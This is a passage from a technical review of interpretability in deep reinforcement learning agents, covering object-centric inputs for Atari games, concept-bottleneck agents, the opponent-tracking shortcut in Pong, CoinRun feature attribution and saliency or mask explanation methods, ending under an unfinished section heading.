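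| Breakout | 290 | 324 | 360 | 271 | 380 | 49 |
| Space Invaders | 543 | 906 | 912 | 802 | 988 | 378 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 | 3,934 |
| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 520 | 449 | 526 | 199 |
| Bank Heist | 1,177 | 876 | 1,330 | 1,300 | 1,274 | not given |
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 100 |

Masking the image rarely lowered scores and sometimes raised them substantially. In Ms. Pac-Man, class planes more than doubled the score. The exceptions include Amidar, where pixels did best, and Bank Heist, where object masks scored 26% less than pixels. However, the pixel agent in these comparisons was not the strongest possible baseline. A DQN agent that used pixels scored 1,035 in Space Invaders and 8,987 in River Raid, more than any of the masked PPO agents.

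The property list matched the other inputs in simple games such as Boxing and Pong, but it scored 47% lower than pixels in Ms. Pac-Man and 83% lower in Breakout. Blüml and colleagues blame excessive compression, which they say removes spatial relations. The list's omission of the maze cannot explain its lower score in Ms. Pac-Man, because the masks omit the maze too.

A list of coordinates records where the listed objects are, so the difficulty may lie in using the information. A convolution can detect a ghost next to the player with the same weights anywhere on the screen, whereas a network given a list must learn which pairs of numbers to compare. The list also covers two frames instead of four and needs a different kind of network, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of abstraction.

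### What a mask can hide

The masks in River Raid show the enemies and the fuel depots but not the river, although the player's jet crashes if it hits a bank. The masked agents still matched the pixel agent, and Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents can learn the river's course by playing. They then tested the same agents on a straight river of constant width. The pixel agent's score fell by 15%, to 6,689, while the four masked agents lost about two thirds, scoring between 2,705 and 2,932, apparently because they had memorised the original course. The straight river is not harder in itself, since the DQN agent's score rose to 13,066.

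Masks protected agents against changes of colour. When the researchers recoloured the two fighters in Boxing, the pixel agent dropped from 96 points to −2, while the agent with binary masks still scored 96. The agent with object masks, which keep the original colours, scored 77. But OCAtari finds objects by reading the console's memory, so recolouring the screen does not affect it. An extractor that worked from the image might have failed too.

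Sorting objects into classes can also create a weakness. In one version of Amidar, the enemies look like pigs but behave as before. The pixel agent lost 2% of its score in this version, while the agent with class planes lost 79%. The pigs probably count as a new class, so they appear on a plane that the agent never learned to use.

### Agents that reason with named concepts

Even with a readable input, an ordinary network may still choose the actions. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to make every step readable. Their agents, called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents or SCoBots, work in three stages:

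$$s_t \xrightarrow{\ \omega\ } \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ } \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ } a_t$$

The object extractor turns recent frames into a set of objects with properties such as class, position and colour. The relation extractor then uses fixed formulas to compute relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. The action selector uses these relations to choose an action. An optional link also passes it the object properties directly, for decisions that depend on something like an object's height on the screen. This link carries only named quantities, so in principle it does not make the agent harder to read.

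The action selector is first a small network with two layers of 64 units, trained with PPO. The researchers then distil it into a decision tree by fitting yes-or-no tests to the network's choices. In one example from Skiing, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

Removing the relations noticeably reduced the network's performance in only one of nine games, but it reduced the tree's performance in six. A network can compute a distance by subtracting one coordinate from another. A tree only compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it needs many tests to approximate the same subtraction.

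People can also guide these agents by removing objects, relations or actions they consider irrelevant, and by using the concepts to define extra rewards. The table shows mean scores after 20 million frames of training, with three seeds per agent. The last column is for a pixel agent in an older version of the game software.

| Game | Pixels | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Pixels, older version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
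| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 51.4 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Even without guidance, the SCoBot beat the pixel agent in seven games, tied in Skiing and trailed slightly in Freeway. Several of the leads are small, and the pixel agent was probably weaker than it needed to be. Atari agents normally learn from only the sign of each change in score, but Delfosse and colleagues trained both kinds of agent on the size of the change as well. When they used only the sign, in an older version of the Atari environment, their pixel agent scored 17 times as much in Kangaroo and five times as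 much in Asterix. That version is also easier because it never repeats an action at random, and the researchers give no SCoBot scores for it.

Guidance helped most where the game's own reward is misleading or arrives late. In Skiing, the large reward for passing between the flags comes only at the end. Adding rewards for speed and for approaching the flags raised the score from worse than random play (−17,098) to fairly close to the human reference (−4,336). In Kangaroo, unguided agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys for points. With a reward for progress towards the captive joey, the guided agent completed the level.

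Guidance can also remove useful information. In Boxing, it lowered the score from 97.1 to 69.0. The researchers had removed the objects' previous positions, speed and velocity, so the agent may no longer have been able to tell how its opponent was moving.

### The shortcut in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues read a SCoBot's decision tree for Pong and unexpectedly found that the agent compared the height of its own paddle with that of its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with only a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

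The researchers then hid the opponent while letting it keep playing. Both the SCoBot and the pixel agent fell to the level of random play, so the pixel agent had evidently learned to depend on the opponent too. Its saliency maps had not revealed this dependence, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles. To correct the SCoBot, they removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

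Earlier papers had nearly identified the problem that Delfosse and colleagues describe as previously unknown. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used saliency maps to argue that a strong Pong agent was overfitted to its opponent. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), agents learned a custom version of Pong against an opponent that always followed the ball. They did no better than random play against an opponent that followed it only part of the time, and the paper suggested that they were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Delfosse and colleagues' decision tree added an explicit rule that a person could read and change.

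*HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, includes a version of Pong with a "lazy" opponent, which stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. Blüml and colleagues tested their six agents on this version after training them only on ordinary Pong, where all six had reached the maximum of 21 points. They ran the test twice, the second time with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action.

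| Input | Lazy opponent | Lazy opponent, random repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | −4.38 | −7.06 |
| Object masks | 20.00 | 12.06 |
| Binary masks | 11.25 | 11.56 |
| Class masks | 8.25 | 2.62 |
| Class planes | 12.44 | 16.88 |
| Property list | −21.00 | −19.25 |

Blüml, Delfosse and colleagues conclude that symbolic concepts are not necessary to solve the Pong problem. They suggest that masks and convolutions together favour the ball because it touches the agent's paddle. But the pixel agent has the same convolutions, so convolutions alone cannot be enough. The masks also rank differently in the two tests, and with three seeds per input it is uncertain which mask works best.

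The learning algorithm also matters. C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a whole distribution of returns, scored 18 points from pixels against the lazy opponent. With random repeats, it scored only 1.25 against that opponent, but its score in ordinary Pong also fell, to 10.75.

The property list gave the worst result, so naming the objects does not prevent the shortcut of relying on the opponent. It may even encourage it, because the list gives the opponent's height as a single number. Delfosse and colleagues found the problem by reading the decision tree and solved it by deleting that number. Masks made the agents less dependent on the opponent but would not have revealed the dependence.

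Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found similar limits in a broader test, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They trained agents on ordinary Atari games and tested them on altered versions, most of them easier. SCoBots' performance fell the least over the whole set, by about 20%. On the 15 variants that people also played, SCoBots lost less than 30% in nine, while human players improved in 13. Object-based agents coped well with new colours but often failed when the game's behaviour changed, and the researchers conclude that representing objects is not enough.

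### The cost of finding the objects

Nearly all of these results depend on OCAtari, which reads objects from the emulator's memory almost without error. The object-based agents therefore only had to learn to act, while the pixel agents had to learn both to see and to act from the same reward. The object-based agents' scores show how well an agent can play once it has accurate object data, but they leave out most of the difficulty of extracting that data from an image. A guided SCoBot also trained faster than a pixel agent (about 7.5 hours versus 10.8), but its time doesn't include training an object extractor.

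Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect extractor by giving each object a 5% chance of going missing and adding random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to its coordinates. They tested the networks this way, but not the decision trees. Scores stayed about the same in every game except Kangaroo. In Pong, the paddle is 16 pixels tall, so a 3-pixel error will rarely make the agent miss.

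Real object extractors make mistakes that are harder to handle. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built a SCoBot that extracts objects directly from images. Its extractor learns without labels by reconstructing frames from separate objects and a background, using motion as an additional clue. A clustering algorithm then sorts the objects into classes, and a tracker follows them from frame to frame. They also converted the trained networks into sets of if-then rules. The table gives the best score among four configurations of each agent.

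| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Network with true objects | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Network with learned extractor | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules with true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules with learned extractor | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Pong, the learned extractor lowered the network's score by about two points, to the pixel agent's level. In Boxing it lowered the score by 32 points, although random errors had done no noticeable harm there in the earlier simulation. The extractor was slightly better at detecting and classifying objects in Boxing than in Pong, where it often missed the ball, so detection accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how well the agent will play. This may be because a punch depends on the exact distance between the fighters, and a detector can find both of them while misjudging that distance.

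In Skiing, the extractor misidentified many trees as the player, and the researchers did not train an agent, partly because the game's delayed reward makes it hard to learn. Their method also needs training images that show every kind of object, which is a problem when some appear only late in a game. The rules were not easy to read either. Grandien and colleagues report that there were too many, that their conditions were long, and that several rules with different actions could apply at once.

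### Learning objects and concepts from data

Many newer extractors build on Slot Attention, which *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes as a central component of the field. It uses a fixed number of slots, each a list of numbers, which compete over several rounds to represent different parts of the image. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists recent improvements, including a method that compares slots across time so that each slot keeps following the same object. Slot-based extractors don't need labels, but their slots have no names, and the numbers in a slot are no easier to read than other learned features.

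Another approach is to let a second model supply the concepts during training. *CDE* (2025) takes object outlines from a model trained on images and text and uses them as an imperfect training signal. The agent does not receive the outlines as input, so a mistake in an outline does not directly affect what the agent observes.

Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained all parts of an agent together, from images to actions, to move objects with a simulated robot arm. One layer of the agent's world model, a network that predicts future images and rewards, must predict named concepts such as whether a mug is present. These concept predictions were 91.9% accurate on average on images held back from training. The method requires labels for every concept.

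The layer passes on more than the names suggest. For each concept it computes two vectors from its input, e⁺ for "present" and e⁻ for "absent", and blends them according to the predicted probability p:

$$e = p\,e^{+} + (1-p)\,e^{-}$$

Because both vectors depend on the input, the blend for "mug" can also encode where the mug is or which way it faces. Another vector carries whatever the named concepts leave out. These additions help preserve performance, but they also let the agent act on information outside the named concepts. Balloch found little visible deterioration in the predicted images. The comparison of how well agents adapted to new tasks included different versions of the bottleneck but no agent without one.

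Researchers can also look for concepts an agent has already learned. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), teams of agents learned concepts without labels in a combat task based on the game StarCraft, and the researchers then named each concept by checking which inputs influenced it. Switching individual concepts on or off changed how well the team played, so the agents used them, though the size of the effect varied widely between concepts.

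The most favourable recent result comes from Go. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained an agent on a 7×7 board, then sorted its features into 64 clusters. A second policy that received only the number of the current cluster won 99.1% of its games against a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% for the original agent, so the restriction did not measurably reduce the win rate. However, the input was a grid of stone positions rather than a picture, and the clusters have no names. The opponent was also easy to exploit. Another of Pravetz's agents won 98% of its games even though its features always fell into the same cluster, which means it followed one fixed strategy whatever was on the board.

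The same method failed in Breakout, where a pixel agent that had earned 15.1 points per life earned 0.3 with the bottleneck, no more than random play. Pravetz attributes this to the clusters grouping frames that look alike but call for opposite actions, depending on how the ball is moving. A property list that covers two frames preserves the ball's motion. Blüml and colleagues' property-list agent did poorly in Breakout, but it still scored 49 points, compared with 1.7 for random play.

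## Which encoder designs make learned features easier to read?

Even without masks or concept layers, a designer can try to make an encoder's features easier to decode after training, for example by using fewer layers, removing residual connections or changing the type of pooling. Most research on these choices has measured only the agent's score. The main exception is a 2020 project on the game CoinRun, in which the variety of training levels affected readability as well as the network did.

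### A shorter network for CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the agent must get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level. The agent receives a single 64×64 colour image at each step. Two shaded squares in the image's top left corner show the agent's speed, so it doesn't need stacked frames or memory.

The researchers modified the IMPALA encoder to make it easier to interpret. They removed the residual connections, so that all information has to pass through every layer. They made each pooling window as wide as its stride, and replaced max-pooling with a smoother kind where every value in the window affects the result. They also added fully connected layers and cut the convolutional layers from 12 to 5. Trumpp and colleagues describe the original encoder as having 15 convolutional layers, so the figure of 12 probably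 covers only those inside residual blocks.

Reducing the depth seemed to make the most difference. In the shallower network, the features that identify objects were concentrated in the third convolutional layer instead of being spread over several layers and mixed with less readable features. Each position in the third layer has a theoretical receptive field 24 pixels wide, compared with 78 pixels in the fifth layer, which is wider than the whole image.

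The researchers say that the changes did not noticeably reduce performance. However, training took more resources because they ran four times as many copies of the game in parallel as usual. The smaller network seemed to need larger batches of experience to play as well. The researchers did not measure the effect of each change separately, so it is unclear whether removing the residual connections helped.

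### Finding and naming the features

After about 2 billion steps of training with PPO, the agent failed about one level in 200. One of its outputs, the value, estimates the chance of reaching the coin in this game, discounted for delay. The researchers calculated how much each activation in the third layer contributed to that estimate.

A simple way is to multiply each activation by the output's sensitivity to it, but this fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose an output rises with an activation until both reach 1, then stays at 1. At an activation of 2 the sensitivity is zero, so the activation appears to contribute nothing, even though the output would be 0 without it. The method of integrated gradients averages the sensitivity along the way from zero to the actual activation:

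$$\text{contribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

where a stands for the layer's activations and F for the rest of the network. In the example, the average sensitivity is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

The layer has 32 channels, meaning 32 numbers at each position. The researchers collected the contributions from a few thousand frames and compressed them into a few patterns, each a weighted combination of channels. Most patterns were close to a single channel. To name a pattern, they looked at the image patches that activated it most strongly. They found patterns for buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left, and one that responded to both the agent and enemies moving right.

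The feature names are approximate. For example, the coin feature also responds to one of the speed squares when it is white. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so later layers can distinguish the two by position.

The features helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. In one frame, the agent's value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the agent mistook a curved yellow-brown shape for a coin. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the agent mistook its own crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

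### Making the agent blind to a hazard

To check that the agent really used these features, the researchers edited its weights. If v is the direction of a feature among the 32 channels, the edit multiplies the activations at each position by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

before the next layer uses them. This removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

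| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw 34 times as common and had almost no effect on other causes of death. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around after the agent has failed to detect them.

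However, the edited agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent. When the researchers made them invisible, the original agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited agent did. Further edits that didn't harm the agent's other abilities had at most about half the effect of invisibility. The agent must therefore also detect buzzsaws in ways that the named feature does not capture.

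### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers found readable features only in agents trained on many levels, and mainly at the level of objects. CoinRun randomises where objects go, but it draws them from a small set of pictures and always follows the same simple rules. These findings led to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be readable if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. An agent trained on a few levels can memorise them, for example by learning how many steps remain until the end, whereas one trained on thousands needs features that work in levels it has never seen.

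To test this, the researchers trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels. Two of the researchers then rated the readability of eight features from each agent, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The table shows averages over the two agents for each set, and the readability scores are also averaged over the two raters.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on unseen levels | Readability | Range of ratings |
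|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents played their training levels almost perfectly, so a high score on those levels is a poor guide to readability. Success on unseen levels is a better guide, but it rose by 11 percentage points between 100 and 1,000 training levels while readability did not improve.

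The ratings are also subjective. One researcher rated an agent trained on 100 levels at 52.5%, and the other rated it at 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the agent's value estimates, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. They consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Still, this is evidence against a general conflict between readability and performance, because more varied training improved both while the architecture stayed fixed. The finding is less useful for Atari, where the levels hardly vary.

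Clearly readable object features in an agent trained on only a few fixed levels would count against the "only if" half of the hypothesis. The "if" half would be doubtful if agents trained on varied levels often had unreadable features for task-relevant objects. A single exception would not refute the hypothesis, because the researchers claim only that it holds very often.

One of their own results fits the hypothesis poorly. They tried to generate images that would strongly activate particular features, but beyond the first layer they got only clouds of colour. Retraining the agent with randomly generated characters and objects did not help. They suggest that CoinRun requires little visual skill, so diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task demands. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute unless researchers decide in advance what counts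 as diverse.

### The five-layer network in Heist

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, applies the five-layer network to Heist, a Procgen game. The agent must collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open locks and reach a gem. A network that receives one frame at a time can do this because Procgen games are designed to need little memory (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

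After about 800 million steps, the agent's average reward was 9.99 out of 10. But the small network could not learn the game from the usual 200 to 500 fixed levels and needed an unlimited supply of levels, while the full IMPALA encoder can learn from a limited set. The small network had learned 100 fixed levels of CoinRun without trouble, so how much shortening the encoder hurts learning seems to depend on the game.

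The features in Heist were harder to name. One experiment repeated the same walk down a corridor with a different object at the end each time. The same channels responded to all four objects, but with different strengths. In two of the later convolutional layers, the responses to different objects had average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 over the walk.

This shared code was easy to manipulate. In a maze without locks, the unmodified agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it choose the green key in 94%, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52%. Strongly negative activations marked the places the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected the objects there. Setting the activations in some regions to zero made the agent avoid those regions.

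Sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects either. With four times as many features as the original layer, they preserved 99.6% of the agent's performance in one layer and 102% in another, but individual features still responded to several objects. An earlier study of the Procgen game Maze, where the only target is a piece of cheese, did find channels devoted to the cheese. The number of goals may therefore affect readability as much as the encoder does. Most of the Heist results come from one saved version of one agent, so another agent might have learned to represent the objects differently.

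Heist may not be a counterexample to the diversity hypothesis, even though the agent trained on unlimited levels. Some first-layer channels detected individual objects with over 90% accuracy. The order of the keys also never varied, so a defender of the hypothesis could argue that training was diverse in its mazes but not in its goals, and that we shouldn't expect readable goal features. A version of Heist with a random key order would test this.

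### Grouping situations during training

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, add a module that organises an agent's features during training. The module compresses each frame's features into a shorter list of numbers, then groups the compressed features into clusters, which it updates as training continues. Earlier studies mostly applied t-SNE after training, which can give a different arrangement each time it is run, and then labelled the results by hand.

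The paper reports that the agent's features group frames by meaning, and it uses the clusters to study how the agent's policy is organised. Procgen is well suited to finding such groups because frames from two random levels can differ in most of their pixels and still show the same situation, such as a jump over a gap. If both frames fall in the same cluster, similar appearance is unlikely to be the reason.

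The clusters make whole situations readable, not individual features. They can show that an agent treats two frames alike, but not which object made it do so. Zhang and colleagues say that the module "integrates seamlessly" into training, but that doesn't mean it has no effect on the score. If the clustering objective also changes the encoder, the features may differ from those that reward alone would produce. Otherwise, the agent learns as it would have without the module.

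### Pooling and depth

Recent encoder research has mostly aimed at higher scores, for example by averaging the feature map instead of flattening it. In the largest networks that Trumpp and colleagues tested, averaging raised the score on unseen Procgen levels by 17% with 35% fewer weights. When they moved the characters in the game Bigfish by a few pixels, the agent's action probabilities changed much less with averaging than with flattening.

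There is a reason to think that averaging could also make features easier to name. If f is the feature vector at position i and there are N positions, the first fully connected layer computes

$$\text{flattened: } \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i f_i \qquad\qquad \text{averaged: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W f_i$$

before adding a constant. With flattening, each position has its own weights W, so a channel can mean "coin" in one place and "speed" in another, as in CoinRun. With averaging, every position shares the same weights, which makes such double meanings harder to use. They remain possible, because convolutional layers can work out some positions from the padding at the image border.

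The diversity hypothesis supposes that readable features arise because an agent generalises well. If so, averaging should also make features more readable by improving generalisation. Trumpp and colleagues did not measure readability, but they trained their agents on 200 levels in Procgen's easy setting, so measuring it in those agents could show whether better generalisation improves readability when the number of levels stays the same.

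Sokar and Castro applied Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that produces a saliency map from a network's gradients, to agents with an enlarged fully connected layer. The map for the ordinary agent highlighted irrelevant background, while the map for the agent with averaging highlighted important parts of the game. These maps are illustrations, without ratings or measurements. The agent with averaging also played better, so its clearer map may just reflect a better policy.

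The CoinRun researchers removed layers to make features easier to find, whereas Sokar and Castro found that adding residual blocks to the encoder greatly improved the score of a network with an enlarged fully connected layer. There could be a real trade-off between readability and score, but neither project measured both at several depths.

### Do residual connections matter?

Kim and colleagues' tests of their V-Simba encoder give a rough idea of how much removing residual connections might reduce performance. V-Simba combines these connections with layers that control the size of the features. The researchers removed one component at a time and tested each version on 29 control tasks, with three runs per task. Without residual connections, the average score fell from 0.549 to 0.526, or about 4%. The uncertainties were 0.060 and 0.081, so the drop could be due to chance. On three difficult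 tasks with a robot hand, success fell from 72.5% to 62.3%, again with wide uncertainty.

V-Simba also shows that an encoder can perform well without very large windows. It does much of its processing with 1×1 convolutions, which combine channels at one position without bringing in neighbouring ones. The receptive-field formula gives each position in its final 5×5 map a window 41 pixels wide, about half the width of the image. The whole agent has 5.0 million weights and trains slightly faster than DrQ-v2, a standard agent for such tasks, which has 7.2 million. Kim and colleagues examined how stable training was and how many units had stopped responding, but not whether people could interpret the features.

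The same gap exists for *Hadamax Encoding*, whose encoder multiplies the outputs of parallel layers and then applies max-pooling. This encoder improved the score of PQN, a recent relative of DQN, by 80% across 57 Atari games. A product is large only when both of its factors are, so each feature may represent a combination of two patterns, which could make it harder to name.

### Learning which inputs to ignore

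Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, tested a readable component that improves learning, though not on images. Their agents receive a list of variables, such as positions and speeds, and learn one weight for each:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \sigma(\phi_i)\, s_i$$

The sigmoid function σ keeps each weight between 0 and 1. Each parameter φ starts at zero, so every weight starts at 0.5. The agent learns the weights from its ordinary training objective. Unlike an attention mask, they do not depend on the current situation.

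The researchers added 40 irrelevant variables to each of 12 control tasks. Half were random noise and half depended on the agent's own actions. Under three learning algorithms, agents with the mask performed much closer to agents that received only the relevant variables. The mask also outperformed MaDi, an earlier method whose mask changes with the observation, under one algorithm and roughly matched it under another.

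Irrelevant inputs can slow learning even with unlimited data. Suppose the correct output is mX + c, and an irrelevant input D varies randomly between 0 and 1. Because D averages 0.5, the learner can at first use D to produce part of the constant c, but then has to unlearn this. In Senapati and Hanna's analysis, the mask tends to shrink the weight on D while this happens.

The result does not carry over directly to pixels, because a patch of the screen can be empty in one frame and contain an enemy in the next, whereas an irrelevant joint angle stays irrelevant. A fixed mask over an image could therefore remove only regions that never matter.

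In the reacher-hard task, all but two of the weights ended close to 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task, the weights stayed in between, although the relevant variables still ranked higher. Sharper masks, whose weights are closer to 0 or 1, went with better performance, perhaps because both come from successful learning. The researchers could check the masks because they knew which variables were relevant, but they did not test whether the masks helped people understand the agents. They found that a steeper sigmoid gives sharper masks, but one that is too steep can lead the agent to give the wrong variables weights near 1.

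## Does explaining an agent after training avoid the cost?

A post-hoc method leaves the trained agent and its score unchanged, so the designer can use whatever encoder learns best. But the explanation may need a lot of computation, miss part of what the agent uses, or describe a simplified agent that behaves differently from the real one.

### Blurring one spot at a time

A widely used blurring test for Atari agents comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. To test the location (i, j) in the current frame I, it mixes the frame with a blurred copy A:

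$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

M is a soft round spot centred on (i, j), so only the area around that point becomes blurred. The location's saliency is half the squared change in the agent's output, calculated separately for the policy and the value:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u(I) - u(\Phi)\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(\Phi)\right)^2$$

Here u is the list of the network's action scores before a softmax turns them into probabilities, and V is the network's estimate of future reward. The researchers repeated the test at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the results into a map.

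To check the saliency maps, the researchers trained agents to imitate an expert player on frames with an added row of "hint pixels" that revealed the expert's move. Control agents learned from frames with random hint pixels. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games tested.

They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the videos alone, 35.5% chose the control agent and 48.4% chose the agent that relied on hints. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% chose the other. A second viewing could explain some of the change, because no group watched the plain videos twice. But students generally wrote that they had switched because one agent attended to the hint pixels.

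The hint pixels provided a known answer to check against. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that with an ordinary agent, nobody can confirm that a heatmap shows the network's true reason.

The formula can also miss information the agent uses. Blurring an empty, evenly coloured area changes nothing, so the map stays dark there even if the agent depends on that area being empty, as it might with a trip wire in Space Invaders. If two objects carry the same information, the agent can use one while the other is blurred, so both may look unimportant. Because only the current frame is blurred, an agent with an LSTM can still remember where the ball was heading.

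### Finding a small region that is enough

SSINet, the mask network mentioned earlier, looks for a small part of the image that is enough to produce the agent's action. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, first trained an agent and recorded 50,000 frames with its actions. They then froze the agent and trained a decoder that turns its features into an image-sized mask m. For frames s and the agent's policy π, the decoder minimises

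$$L = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(m_i \odot s_i) - \pi(s_i)\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m_i\rVert_1$$

The first part of the loss penalises any change in the agent's output when it receives the masked frame. The second part adds up the mask values, which penalises keeping pixels. The number α sets the balance between the two. Raising it shrinks the bright region, so the region's size depends partly on the researchers' choice of α.

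Shi and colleagues tested SSINet in Duckietown, a driving simulator, with an agent trained on one map. On nine of ten maps, the agent earned more reward with masked images than with full ones, probably because the mask removed distracting background. This improvement is a problem when the mask is used to explain the agent's behavior. If the agent avoids some of its usual mistakes when it sees masked images, the mask may be hiding what caused them.

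The researchers trained new Atari agents that received only the pixels each method's masks kept. The table shows average returns over five training runs.

| Game | Gradient saliency | Blurring | SSINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 820 | 1,741 | 2,755 |
| Seaquest | 836 | 1,830 | 2,357 |
| Space Invaders | 298 | 563 | 740 |

SSINet's masks clearly preserved more of what an agent needs to learn these games. However, a new agent may use the pixels the masks keep differently from the original agent, so the scores do not show that the masks explain the original agent. The comparison also lacks an agent trained on full images, which would show how much the masks discard.

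Multiplying an image by a mask leaves black pixels black whatever the mask value, so the penalty pushes the mask towards zero on black objects, even those that matter. This happened in Tennis, and Shi and colleagues had to add a small value to every pixel to make the method work.

### Matching actions or matching rewards

In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues object that matching actions explains the neural network rather than its task. Steering a car left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid a collision and earn the same reward, but a mask trained to match actions must preserve the difference. Conversely, an agent may move right to catch one ball or to avoid another, and action matching could give the same explanation for both because the action is the same.

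Their alternative looks for a small mask that preserves the reward R:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[-\left(R(s,\pi(s)) - R(s,\pi(m \odot s))\right)^2\right] - \alpha \lVert m\rVert_1$$

Yang and colleagues train the mask network to maximise J. They use reinforcement learning rather than ordinary gradient descent because the reward comes from the environment, which gives the network no formula to differentiate. Each episode lasts a single step so that both actions start from the same state.

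In Duckietown, action matching highlighted the white lines on both sides of the road and the yellow line in the middle. Reward matching usually highlighted only the right white line. The researchers then removed each line in turn, with 100 random seeds. Performance barely changed without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left white line and fell sharply without the right one.

This shows that the agent did not need the yellow line to drive well, but the line may still have affected its exact steering. When the researchers removed the line, the masked agent's actions differed more from the original's, and when they added two more yellow lines, the actions differed less. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that action matching helps users predict what an agent will do. If the explanation is meant to be faithful to the network, the yellow line may belong in it.

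Reward matching also suits driving better than many Atari games. Duckietown gives feedback on speed and lane position at every step, whereas most steps in Pong earn no reward, whatever the agent does. On those steps, any mask preserves the immediate reward, so the penalty favours an empty one. Yang and colleagues also propose comparing rewards over several steps, but those steps still have to cover the delay between an action and its result.

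Agents trained on the pixels kept by reward matching scored 2,802 in Enduro, 2,561 in Seaquest and 738 in Space Invaders. These scores are close to SSINet's, so matching rewards instead of actions made little difference on this measure.

### Explaining one action against another

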